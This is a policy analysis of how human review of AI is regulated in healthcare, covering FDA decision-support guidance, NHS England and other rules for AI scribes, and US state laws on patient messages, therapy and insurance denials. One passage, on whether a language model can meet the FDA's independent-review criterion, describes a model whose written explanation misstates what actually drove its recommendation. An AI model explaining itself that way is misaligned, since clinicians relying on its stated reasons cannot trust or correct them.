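Part of this argument is automation bias, which the FDA says can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency reasons that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information.

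Whether the FDA intends to oversee software that predicts a patient's risk can depend on how soon the predicted harm could happen. The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee. But Deoras told the town hall that neither a prediction about the next 24 hours nor use in acute care automatically makes software a device. That depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. Covington notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

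Lawyers have objected to this part of the guidance since 2022. Regulatory attorney Brad Thompson argued that Congress never put time-critical decisions into the definition of a device, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is thin support for a rule with such wide effects, although later experiments have tested automation bias in clinicians directly.

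The statutory argument is closer than the critics suggest. The exclusion does not mention urgency, but it requires software to enable review, and an explanation that nobody has time to read arguably does not enable it. Congress also required the government, before bringing excluded decision support back under device law, to consider whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for a recommendation.

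But the critics can also cite that passage. Congress made the time a clinician has to review a recommendation one factor in a procedure that requires the FDA to publish its finding and evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment. By treating urgency as part of the basic test, the FDA can reach the same result without that procedure.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment. It reissued the guidance on 29 January, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions that did not fit the new text. The law firm Polsinelli had already suggested in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (The National Law Review, 2026) that the wording might be an oversight.

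The most important change is for software that gives one answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score failed the recommendations criterion, because the FDA thought it directed clinicians instead of supporting them. The FDA still interprets the statute this way, but it now says it will use enforcement discretion (it does not intend to enforce the device requirements) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

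A product that benefits from this policy is still legally a device. The FDA has chosen not to regulate it and could reverse that decision without a new law from Congress. Software that meets all four criteria is different because Congress has excluded it from the definition of a device.

The FDA also moved its discussion of urgency from the recommendations criterion to the independent-review criterion. Enforcement discretion covers software that fails only the recommendations criterion, so the move excludes software that gives a single, urgent recommendation.

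The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias and the level of automation, but it does not repeat or rebut this argument. The FDA has therefore relaxed its treatment of the kind of output it had considered more likely to cause over-reliance.

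There is a good case for the change. Covington explains that the old approach seemed to require a list of options even where only one was clinically appropriate. Adding worse treatments to a good recommendation hardly makes it safer. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried that makers would limit what generative AI could do in medicine to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation. Marty Makary, the commissioner who issued the new text, said the FDA was getting "out of the way" of decision tools that doctors find useful.

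The difficulty is deciding when only one option is appropriate. The FDA does not say how to do this, so the developer makes the first judgement. In one FDA example, software that normally lists several possible diagnoses may show only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the software is wrong about the alternatives, the clinician sees the evidence for the diagnosis it chose but may never see the ones it rejected. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises developers, interprets the policy narrowly. It says the FDA still expects a list of all the appropriate options but accepts that some lists contain one item.

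The FDA also relaxed what it asks makers to explain. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now asks for the "general approach", in as much detail as the intended user needs, and says the summary could include logic or methods. This makes the criterion easier for complex AI to meet, but clinicians may learn less about how the software reached its answer.

### A drafted radiology summary

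Of the FDA's examples, the radiology summary is the closest to an AI scribe. Suppose a radiologist examines Mrs Carter's knee X-ray and records a narrowed joint space and bony spurs. Software summarises these findings for the report and, using clinical guidelines, adds a specific diagnosis of osteoarthritis. In the FDA's example, a professional should review, revise and finalise the draft.

The software meets the images-and-signals criterion because it works from the radiologist's words and never analyses the X-ray. It meets the medical-information criterion because radiology reports and clinical guidelines count as medical information.

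The software fails the recommendations criterion because it offers a specific diagnosis instead of a set of options, although a professional receives the draft, as Congress requires. The FDA will not enforce the device rules, however, because it considers only one output clinically appropriate in this case.

The FDA assumes that the product meets the independent-review criterion and does not describe what the radiologist would see. Based on the FDA's recommendations, the draft should identify the guideline and its date, show which findings support osteoarthritis and point out any missing information. Showing only the word "osteoarthritis" and an approve button would not be enough, so requiring a professional to finalise the draft does not by itself satisfy the criterion.

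If the same software measured the joint space from the X-ray, it would become a device that the FDA intends to oversee, because it would be analysing a medical image. Clinician review cannot make up for failing the images-and-signals criterion. This holds even though the radiologist would still review, revise and finalise the draft, and may be well placed to check it with the same X-ray on the screen.

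Faruq and Deoras (2026) note in their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that a product fails the medical-information criterion if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. Urgency can also make software a device. In a separate FDA example, software takes a radiologist's score from the head scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The software uses only the radiologist's report, but it is a device because the decision cannot wait.

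A scribe that only writes up what people said may not need to meet these criteria. Covington notes that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which has its own exclusion. If the scribe adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned, it is much closer to the radiology product.

### Does anyone have to do the check?

Congress requires that the maker intend to enable an independent review, but not that a clinician carry one out. The chemotherapy tool would still meet the criterion if the doctors at a hospital accepted every recommendation and never opened a study. The depression tool fails even if a psychiatrist looks up every trial herself, because the software did not give her the means to find them.

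This is a reasonable way to regulate a product, because the FDA can examine what software displays but cannot watch every appointment, and the maker does not control how many patients a doctor sees in a morning. But a product can satisfy the criterion even if its users rely on it completely, so the hospital or practice that uses it has to find out whether clinicians check its recommendations.

The FDA does not require proof that clinicians could check the output successfully. It says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but Deoras told the town hall that the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind. The agency may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product meets the criterion. The officials said makers have the option of asking the FDA whether it considers their product a device.

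A software maker could test whether clinicians can check its recommendations by giving them a set that includes some wrong ones and counting how many errors they find using only the information on the screen. A low count would suggest that the software's explanation does not enable much of a review, even if it looks complete.

### Can a language model meet the criterion?

The FDA has not ruled out software that uses large language models. Deoras said at the town hall that such software "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The 2026 guidance hardly mentions AI, except as one of the methods a maker might describe.

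Language models can produce citations and written explanations, both of which look like a basis for a recommendation. A citation gives the clinician something outside the model to check. If a tool recommends adding a second blood pressure drug for Mrs Carter and links to a page of a guideline, her doctor can read the page and decide whether it supports the advice, without knowing how the model works. This is close to the FDA's examples, in which the clinician can compare the patient's details with a published guideline.

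However, an accurate citation can still mislead. The model may have found one study in favour of a drug and missed three against it, and a doctor who opens the link will find nothing wrong. The FDA's chemotherapy example partly addresses this, because the tool also explains how it selected the studies. A language model that searches the literature would need to give a similar explanation, which a list of references at the end of its answer does not provide.

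A written explanation is weaker evidence. The model generates it the same way as the recommendation, as likely-sounding text, so it does not record what produced the answer. The model might write that it chose a drug because of Mrs Carter's age when another detail in the prompt determined the choice. The doctor can judge whether the stated reason is medically sound, but cannot tell from the text whether it was the real one.

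Whether a generated explanation is legally enough depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. If it means the supporting evidence and reasoning, a sound argument with real sources could be enough, wherever the argument came from. If it means what actually led the software to its output, a generated explanation does not reveal it. The FDA asks for sources that a clinician can consult, which favours the first meaning, but it also faults the mammogram tool for not revealing the key variables that influenced its recommendations, which favours the second. The looser "general approach" wording makes the first meaning easier to defend than it was in 2022.

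The first meaning seems more practical for clinicians. A doctor who asks a colleague for advice can't inspect the colleague's brain, but can ask for reasons and check them. Unlike a model, though, a colleague usually knows something about the patient and can say "I'm not sure". A model's written explanation may sound equally confident whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so only the parts that the doctor can check elsewhere should count towards independent review.

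The FDA expects a software maker to state the intended use, the patients and the required inputs, but a chatbot accepts almost any question. The consultancy Hardian Health gives the example of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. A user can describe one patient and receive one specific diagnosis, and Hardian Health considers it unclear whether such products are medical devices.

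The FDA began to address some of these questions on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the discussion paper. The FDA points out that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. A tool could therefore give Mrs Carter's doctor a list of options in its first answer and name one drug in its fifth.

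The FDA also asks whether the risk depends on who uses the software, since a generalist may be less able than a specialist to judge an answer. It says that considering whether users know enough to evaluate an output appears consistent with the independent-review criterion. If the agency adopted this view for decision support, the same chatbot with the same citations might meet the criterion for cardiologists but not for family doctors.

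The paper is not binding and does not change the January guidance. The FDA is accepting comments on it until 19 October 2026. The paper's ideas include periodic retesting, having clinicians review samples of output, and ways to detect when an outside company has changed the underlying model. These would apply to devices. A language model that met all four decision-support criteria would not be a device, so device law would not require its maker to do any of this. After the paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

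## What must a clinician do before an AI-written note is used?

A clinician who uses an AI scribe must read the draft, correct it and approve it. NHS England, a professional authority in New South Wales and several medical defence organisations (bodies that advise doctors and help them with claims and complaints) all give this instruction. None exempts scribes that fall outside medical device law. They give much less detail on how to check the draft. A Texas statute requires review of AI-created records, but it may not cover a doctor who uses a scribe only to write notes.

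### What NHS England asks of clinicians

According to the law firm Bird & Bird, NHS England updated its guidance to version 3 on 29 July 2026, the same day the MHRA published its own. The NHS England guidance is mainly for the chief information officers who bring scribes into hospitals and practices. In one line of the quick guide at the start, NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output "prior to further actions".

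NHS England's page for health professionals, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, says the user of the scribe is "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. The user must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the information enters the record. Mrs Carter's GP must therefore check each draft, even if the last two hundred were fine.

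NHS England says that if the scribe has translated the consultation from another language, someone who understands that language may need to confirm the translation. Clinicians should also remove details about other people that they would have left out of their own notes, such as a patient's remark about her brother's drinking.

NHS England has given three different deadlines for the review. In version 3, the review must come before "further actions". On the page for professionals, corrections must be made before the text enters the record. In their joint letter of July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA told boards that users must review, validate and approve information before it is "relied upon for patient care".

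The difference matters for a scribe that files every draft at midnight unless the doctor objects. Under the rule for professionals, the practice is in breach as soon as an uncorrected mistake is filed. Under the letter, an unread draft could arguably stay in the record until a colleague used it to treat Mrs Carter, and the colleague would probably assume that her GP had read it. The rule for professionals is the safest, because the GP cannot control who opens a note once it is filed.

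### What the hospital or practice must do

Two clinical safety standards apply to every scribe in the NHS: DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy a product. NHS England tells buyers to ask for the clinical safety case report that the supplier writes under DCB0129. The hospital or practice still has to do its own assessment, because the same scribe can be riskier in one clinic than in another.

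NHS England first tells organisations to name a clinical safety officer, normally a clinician with training in the risks of health software. The organisation then writes a hazard log, which lists the ways the scribe could contribute to harm and what the organisation will do about each. It also needs a monitoring plan, a data protection assessment and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the scribe is safe enough to use in that setting. These requirements also apply to pilots, which NHS England limits to four months.

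A practice's hazard log could include the entry "the note lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking". Possible causes include a remark the microphone missed and an out-of-date medication list in the chart. The harm could be a wrong prescription. Review by the GP is the obvious control, but it is vulnerable to automation bias and overreliance, which NHS England lists among the risks that organisations need to reduce. A safety officer could therefore add a control that does not depend on the GP's attention, such as switching off the import from the chart or having the software mark every imported line.

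Small practices may struggle to write hazard logs and safety cases. In version 3, NHS England still promised templates for them in "early 2026", a date that had already passed. It now plans to publish such material throughout 2026 and 2027, according to its page *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Until then, a practice without the skills can ask for help from its integrated care board, the regional NHS body that plans and funds local services.

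Once the scribe is in use, NHS England expects organisations to keep auditing clinical documentation and to review incident reports and system performance. They should also collect and analyse their own data independently and compare it with the manufacturer's. NHS England does not say how many notes to audit, how often, or what error rate should make an organisation stop using the product. Each organisation defines its own measures of accuracy.

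Auditors also need something to compare the notes with. NHS England's sample wording for explaining the scribe to patients includes a promise that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". If a GP misses an error and keeps that promise, the recording will be gone when auditors check the note. An organisation could keep the audio from a small sample of visits for audit, but it would have to change what it tells those patients.

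Staff training covers how to speak so that the scribe picks up what matters, where to put the microphone and how to explain the scribe to patients. NHS England wants trainers to remind staff of their duty to review and revise the scribe's notes, and to plan retraining for when an update adds functions. Staff report safety problems through the local incident system, which feeds a national NHS database. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care services in England, may look for evidence of the training and of a process for reporting incidents.

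### What a place on the supplier registry proves

NHS England published the first edition of its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* in January 2026. By October, the registry listed 30 suppliers. NHS England states there that all assurance and decision-making "sits with your local NHS organisation, not NHS England".

The February 2026 notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), sets out what suppliers had to submit. The main items show how far the documents can take a buyer:

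| The supplier sends | What a buyer can learn | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A signed declaration about capability, functionality and performance | A responsible officer stands behind the claims | Whether the claims are true |
| Videos of up to three minutes for each capability, including clinical review and approval | Whether the product has a review step and what it looks like | Whether busy clinicians find errors with it |
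| A document on accuracy, limits on the model, bias and monitoring | How the supplier measures its product | Whether an independent test would give the same result |
| A completed assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's baseline for digital products | Whether the supplier has the certificates and paperwork the NHS expects | How often the notes are wrong |
| Case studies or reports of benefit in the NHS | Where the product has been useful | Error rates, unless the study measured them |

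A commercial team working for NHS England reviews each submission within two weeks, tells the supplier about missing documents and gives feedback on the videos. The process does not include checking notes against recordings. Suppliers are responsible for keeping their own documents up to date, so a video from January may show a version of the scribe that is no longer in use by October.

In February, the registry required suppliers to prove that they held Class I registration with the MHRA and carried out post-market surveillance. The notice of 29 July, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, omits both from the list of things to demonstrate, but its opening paragraph still says that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Version 3 of the guidance asks for registration only "as applicable", while Bird & Bird told suppliers after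 the change that they would "generally need to be registered". A practice manager therefore cannot tell from the registry whether a scribe is a registered device, or whether its supplier has to monitor errors after the sale, so the practice has to ask for the documents and read them.

It should also try the product. Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft are all on the English registry, and all had products in the Australian review, which found likely device functions in most of the scribes it examined. The versions sold in England may differ, but a three-minute video of a scribe writing a good summary would not show whether it also suggests treatments.

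### What Texas requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they act within the scope of their licence and no other state or federal law prohibits the particular use. The practitioner must also review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board".

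"All records" sounds as if it covers every AI-written note in the state. But the review is a condition for using AI diagnostically, which includes getting recommendations on a diagnosis or a course of treatment from the patient's record. How far it reaches depends on what else the doctor uses:

- A doctor whose scribe only writes up the visit is not, on the natural reading, using AI for diagnostic purposes. The condition does not apply.
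- If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis or a drug and the doctor uses that function, the condition applies. The doctor must also tell patients about the AI.
- If the doctor has a plain scribe and a separate diagnostic tool, the words "all records" seem to bring in the scribe's notes too, because they are not limited to records that the diagnostic tool created. A narrower reading, on which only records connected with the diagnostic use count, is also possible.

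If a plain scribe counted as diagnostic because doctors diagnose from their notes, almost every use of a medical record would be diagnostic, and the phrase "diagnostic purposes" would exclude very little. *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, Pierce's summary for members of the Texas Medical Association, also presents the review as a duty of physicians who use AI for diagnostic purposes.

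An earlier version of the bill required practitioners to review AI-created records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1188*, which a House committee issued before the House amended the bill. The final Act instead requires them to review the records to the medical board's standards. Doctors are familiar with those standards, but the Act itself no longer mentions accuracy in connection with the review. Oddly, because the Act applies to anyone licensed to provide health care in Texas, a dentist must also review AI records to the medical board's standards, despite answering to a different board.

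The Act sets no deadline for the review. A doctor could arguably comply by reading a note a week later, after a pharmacist had already acted on it, unless the board's standards required an earlier review.

Texas can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. The $250,000 maximum applies to using protected health information knowingly or intentionally for financial gain, which has little to do with failing to review a note. Regulators can also suspend or revoke a licence after three or more violations. Other state laws on AI in health care, including those on messages to patients and on therapy, take different approaches to review.

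### What regulators and defence organisations tell doctors

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors throughout the UK, says on its page *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that its existing standards apply and that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. It has not written separate rules for scribes. Developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a system remain responsible for that work.

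Paragraph 69 of *Good medical practice*, the GMC's core guidance, requires patient records to be "clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible", as reproduced in the GMC's *Extracts from Good medical practice*. Contemporaneous means made at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards. Paragraph 89 requires doctors to take "reasonable steps" to check that information they communicate is accurate, and forbids deliberately leaving out relevant information. Paragraph 89 covers referral letters but is harder to apply to a scribe's omissions, since a GP who fails to notice that the cough is missing has not left it out deliberately. Paragraph 69 is the stronger basis for a duty to check, because a note that names the wrong drug is inaccurate whatever the GP meant.

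The GMC also requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices, and it gives software and digital tools as examples. A scribe that only summarises is software, but it is not a device under the MHRA's guidance, so it is unclear whether a GP who finds a dangerous error from one has this duty. The GMC's separate advice on raising concerns about patient safety would still apply.

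In New South Wales, Australia, councils deal with complaints about health professionals. The Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) warns doctors never to rely on AI-made records without checking each one for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations. The authority also suggests that doctors work out how long the review will take and allow for it in their schedules.

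However, the authority tells doctors to review "the transcript", even though it explains on the same page that the AI drafts the clinical note from the transcript. A doctor who checked only the transcript would miss any mistake the software made in writing the note. The authority also says that scribes do not import test or imaging results and are "only a transcript of a conversation". That is out of date for scribes that can read the chart, such as OLVG's, and a doctor who believed it would not expect an old prescription to appear in the draft.

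In *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools for record management in doctor consultations*, the Australian medical defence organisation MDA National tells the doctor who held the consultation to check the AI note, and edit it if necessary, before it goes into the clinical record. It lists the errors to look for: the software may mishear an accent or slang, attribute the patient's words to the doctor or to a relative in the room, focus on the wrong problem, drop relevant material, or put a symptom under examination findings. MDA National also points out that a draft may carry no patient details, so a doctor who transfers several drafts at the end of the day could put one in the wrong patient's record. This is a reason to review notes promptly, in addition to the risk that the doctor forgets details of the consultation.

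MDA National says notes from the software are "deemed to be signed off/approved by you", so doctors are answerable even for notes they haven't read. MDA National (July 2026) also advises doctors to tell patients that the doctor will check the summary and ensure the record is accurate, and to record the patient's consent. MIPS, another Australian medical defence organisation, likewise tells doctors in *AI scribes* to always check the accuracy of any AI output.

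In Britain, the defence organisation Medical Protection bases its advice on the GMC's standards. White (2025), in *Common medicolegal dilemmas healthcare professionals are facing with the use of AI*, asks doctors to make sure that the notes reflect the consultation and do not omit potentially relevant information. He adds that notes should be proportionate, because unnecessary detail can affect future care. Reviewing a note therefore includes shortening it where needed. If a GP accepts two accurate pages about a patient's knee, a colleague is less likely to notice the one line about her tablets.

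White also explains that members can ask for help with problems caused by AI only if the system is not fully autonomous and a human "retains oversight or final decision-making authority". A doctor who let a scribe file notes without approval might therefore lose that help, although White does not discuss this case.

A University of Edinburgh review found that scribes fail to capture non-verbal information. In Medical Protection's response, *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* (September 2026), its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, said that gestures, facial expressions and tone are key when doctors assess patients, and that recording them helps doctors recall a case later. If Mrs Carter winces as she stands up, her GP has to add it to the note, and comparing the note with the transcript would not show that it is missing.

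MDDUS, another defence organisation, objects to the burden this places on doctors. Its *AI in the NHS must support doctors* argues that AI should not "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it". Every organisation that tells doctors to check each note transfers some risk to them, although employers also have duties under the English safety standards.

Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, tells patients in its *Ambient documentation FAQs* that every note gets a careful review. This is the group's own public commitment, not a regulator's rule.

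### What the rules leave open

The main texts give these answers on the same points:

| Text | Who reviews | Before what | Against what | How thoroughly | What proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, for organisations | The user | "Further actions" | No rule | No rule | Audits by the organisation |
| NHS England and MHRA letter | The user | Reliance on the output for care | No rule | Review, validate and approve | No rule |
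| NHS England, for professionals | The user, sometimes with a speaker of the patient's language | Entry in the record | No rule | "Meaningful review", every time | An optional line in the letter or summary |
| Texas Legislature | The practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes | No rule | No rule | To the medical board's record standards | No rule |
| General Medical Council | The doctor | No rule specific to AI | No rule | "Reasonable steps" for information the doctor communicates | No rule |
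| Health Professional Councils Authority | The doctor alone | No clear rule | The consultation as it occurred | Every time, for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations | No rule |
| MDA National | The doctor who held the consultation | Entry in the clinical record | No rule | Accuracy and relevant content | No rule; the doctor counts as having approved |
| White, for Medical Protection | The doctor | No rule | The consultation | No potentially relevant omissions, no clutter | No rule for scribe notes |

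The rules agree most on who should review the note, and this is clear in a one-to-one appointment. On a hospital ward round, though, a junior doctor may start the scribe while a consultant does most of the talking and a nurse adds observations. NHS England makes "the user" responsible, which seems to mean the junior doctor, even though the consultant made the decisions. The rules also do not say what should happen to a draft if the doctor responsible for it falls ill before approving it. A colleague who was not in the room could correct the spelling and drug doses but would not know what the patient said.

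No text in the table gives a number of hours for the review. NHS England's "timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" could mean that the clinician should have enough time to read the note properly, or that the review should take place while the consultation is fresh in their memory. Both matter, because a GP who leaves thirty drafts until the evening may have time to read each one but no longer remember which patient had stopped her tablets. The GMC's "as soon as possible" applies to making the record, and doctors could disagree about whether an unapproved draft counts as one.

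Clinicians have a duty to check every note, but none of these organisations specifies how closely they should read each line. Elsayed's proposal for a minimum check ranks the contents of a note, which none of the organisations does. They also do not say whether a GP with one minute per note should read all of it quickly or carefully read only the parts where an error would be dangerous.

The texts also do not make clear what the clinician should compare the draft with. The New South Wales authority tells doctors to review the transcript every time, but to check the transcript itself rather than to check the note against it. No other text requires doctors to open the transcript, and no text requires them to replay the audio. Doing both for every note would use up much of the time a scribe saves, so clinicians usually have only their memory to compare the draft with.

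Mrs Carter's case shows why this matters more than the wording of the approval rule. Her GP could read every line of the draft that afternoon and compare it with the transcript. But if the microphone missed her remark about the cough, the transcript would omit it, and "ramipril 5 mg once daily" would match the chart. The GP could follow every instruction in the table on when and how thoroughly to check and still file the wrong drug. The remaining safeguards are the GP's memory and Mrs Carter herself, and none of these texts requires the GP to show her the note or read the medication list back to her.

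Keeping the recording after the check would help anyone who later questioned the note, but guidance differs between England and Australia. NHS England's sample wording says the recording will be deleted after the check. MIPS warns Australian doctors that they may have to keep audio files and transcripts for a minimum period, because these may contain health information that is not in the medical record. An Australian practice that copied the English wording could promise patients a deletion that the law does not allow.

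Proof that the review took place is the weakest point. NHS England considers it good practice to add a line to a letter or summary saying that an ambient scribe helped the author and that the responsible professional has reviewed the content. If a practice put that line in its template, it would appear even on letters that nobody had read. Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to documenting AI-assisted decisions, advises clinicians to record the system's name and version and to confirm that they reviewed the relevant information, but this also relies on the clinician's own statement.

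The software may hold better evidence of whether the GP read the note. NHS England suggests that buyers ask how long a product keeps data on user interactions, which could include when the GP opened the draft, how long it stayed on the screen and what the GP changed. None of the texts requires organisations to keep or examine such data. Even a complete log would be hard to interpret, because a draft with no edits could mean that the GP checked it carefully and found nothing to correct, or that the GP never read it. The time on screen would help to distinguish the two, unless the GP had left the draft open while seeing the next patient.

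## What human review do laws require for AI in patient messages, therapy, insurance decisions and prescribing?

Several US states have rules on human review for particular uses of AI. In California, a clinic does not have to tell a patient that AI wrote a message if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. Illinois and Maine reserve therapeutic decisions for people, and a growing number of states bar insurers from letting software deny care on its own. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but under the plan they will later check only a sample, by which time patients may already have the drug.

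### Patient messages: review or a disclaimer

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and play at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

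Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. That includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, but not receptionists. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a summary by the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill.

Suppose Mrs Carter's question about ibuprofen goes to a clinic in California, and the drafted reply wrongly assumes that she still takes ramipril. The clinic could handle the draft in three ways:

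- It sends the reply unread, with a disclaimer and a phone number. This is lawful under AB 3030.
- A nurse reads the reply, sees ramipril in the record and sends it without a disclaimer. This is also lawful, although the reply is still wrong.
- A nurse clicks "approve" without reading. The reply now breaks the law because it has no disclaimer, but only the nurse knows.

Mrs Carter might be better off with a reply that no clinician has read, because it comes with a disclaimer that gives her a reason to doubt it and a number to call. Replies that a clinician has reviewed are exempt from both the disclaimer and the contact instructions, even though the clinician can miss the mistake.

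There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A message that a clinician has read and adopted is much like a letter that a secretary typed, and patients would soon ignore a disclaimer that appeared on everything. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to review messages. But reading a message takes time and adding a disclaimer takes almost none, so a busy clinic can use the disclaimer and never read its messages. AB 3030 regulates what the clinic tells the patient about the message and leaves the message's accuracy to ordinary professional standards.

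The Act does not define "read and reviewed" or require the clinician to compare the message with the record, correct it or document the review. But a message sent before anyone has read it needs the disclaimer. The state can act against hospitals and clinics through their licences, and physicians answer to their medical board.

Elsewhere, review does not generally replace disclosure. Texas requires both when doctors use AI for diagnosis. A separate Texas law, HB 149, requires that patients be told when AI is used in their treatment, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

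A newer California bill, the State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), as amended in April, would forbid basing clinical decisions solely on decision-support software and require a licensed professional to use independent judgement when approving those decisions. It would not prohibit AI for documentation that involves no professional judgement, which might exempt a scribe that only writes up the visit, but probably not one that recommends treatment.

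### Therapy: what no review can make lawful

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state, and according to the American Medical Association, they may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as part of therapy, or detect emotions or mental states. They also may not use it to produce recommendations or treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

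Review therefore helps with only the last of these. A therapist can adopt an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing it, but can't make a chatbot-run session lawful by reading the transcript. One good reason for the difference is that a therapist can correct a draft plan before it affects anyone. In a session, the conversation is the treatment, so the client has already heard any chatbot mistakes by the time the therapist reads the transcript.

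The Act allows administrative and supplementary uses of AI, including preparing client records and therapy notes. If the therapist records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI and consent to it.

An AI-written note can still include content that the Act restricts. "Client has slept badly since March" records what the client said. "Recommend weekly exposure therapy", if nobody discussed it, is a therapeutic recommendation that needs review and approval. "Client is depressed", if the software inferred it from the client's voice, may be forbidden even if the therapist agrees. A therapist who buys a scribe would therefore need to know whether it analyses emotion and how to switch that off. The Act does not apply to physicians, so a psychiatrist could use the same scribe without these limits.

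Maine followed in April 2026 with HB 2082. According to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), the law lets licensed mental health professionals use AI only for administrative functions and limited supplementary purposes. They may not use it for therapeutic communications or treatment decisions, and AI may not interact with patients independently. They must also get the patient's consent before using an ambient scribe or other AI recording tool. The article mentions no exception for treatment decisions that a therapist has reviewed. A treatment plan drafted by AI might therefore count as permitted help or as a forbidden decision, depending on how much of the thinking the therapist does.

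From 1 January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before they provide services that involve AI, machine learning or "any other human simulation modality". The rule, as Silverboard and colleagues describe it, does not separate note-writing from therapy, so a therapist who uses a scribe in sessions would be wise to get consent. The rule does not require anyone to review the AI's output, including a scribe's notes.

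Nevada prohibits AI systems from providing anything that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Utah permits mental health chatbots as long as the supplier tells users that they are not talking to a human.

### Insurance: who may refuse to pay

US insurers may decide whether a patient needs a scan or an expensive drug before paying for it. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has required a licensed physician or another qualified provider with relevant expertise to make that decision, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*. An insurer can use AI to organise the file, but not to decide that the care is unnecessary.

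Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people on Medicare. Silverboard and colleagues report that the federal government allows these plans to use AI to assist with prior authorisation decisions (whether to approve treatment in advance). The software must take account of the patient's own condition and the treating doctor's recommendations.

State laws differ in how much they let a reviewer lean on the software:

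| Rule on denials | State | Can the reviewer follow the software's recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Texas | Apparently not, if the recommendation forms part of the decision |
| The reviewer must use independent medical judgement | Arizona; Utah from January 2027 | Only if the reviewer reaches the same view independently |
| A licensed provider must review and approve the denial | Georgia from January 2027 | Yes |
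| AI may not be the sole basis | Nebraska | Yes, if something else supports the denial |

The "sole basis" wording is the weakest, because a reviewer who glances at the chart and agrees with the software can claim to have relied on both. Washington also allows only licensed or qualified health professionals to make the denial. Even the stricter wording is hard to enforce from a single file, because the patient gets the same letter whether the reviewer judged the case independently or hurriedly approved the software's recommendation.

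In Maryland, insurers must report to the insurance commissioner every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI in making them. The commissioner can investigate a significant increase in these decisions. A jump in denials just after an insurer installs new software is a reason to ask whether its reviewers are really making the decisions.

These laws focus on refusals, and several let insurers approve care automatically. This is sensible because a doctor has already recommended the care and the patient gains nothing from a delay.

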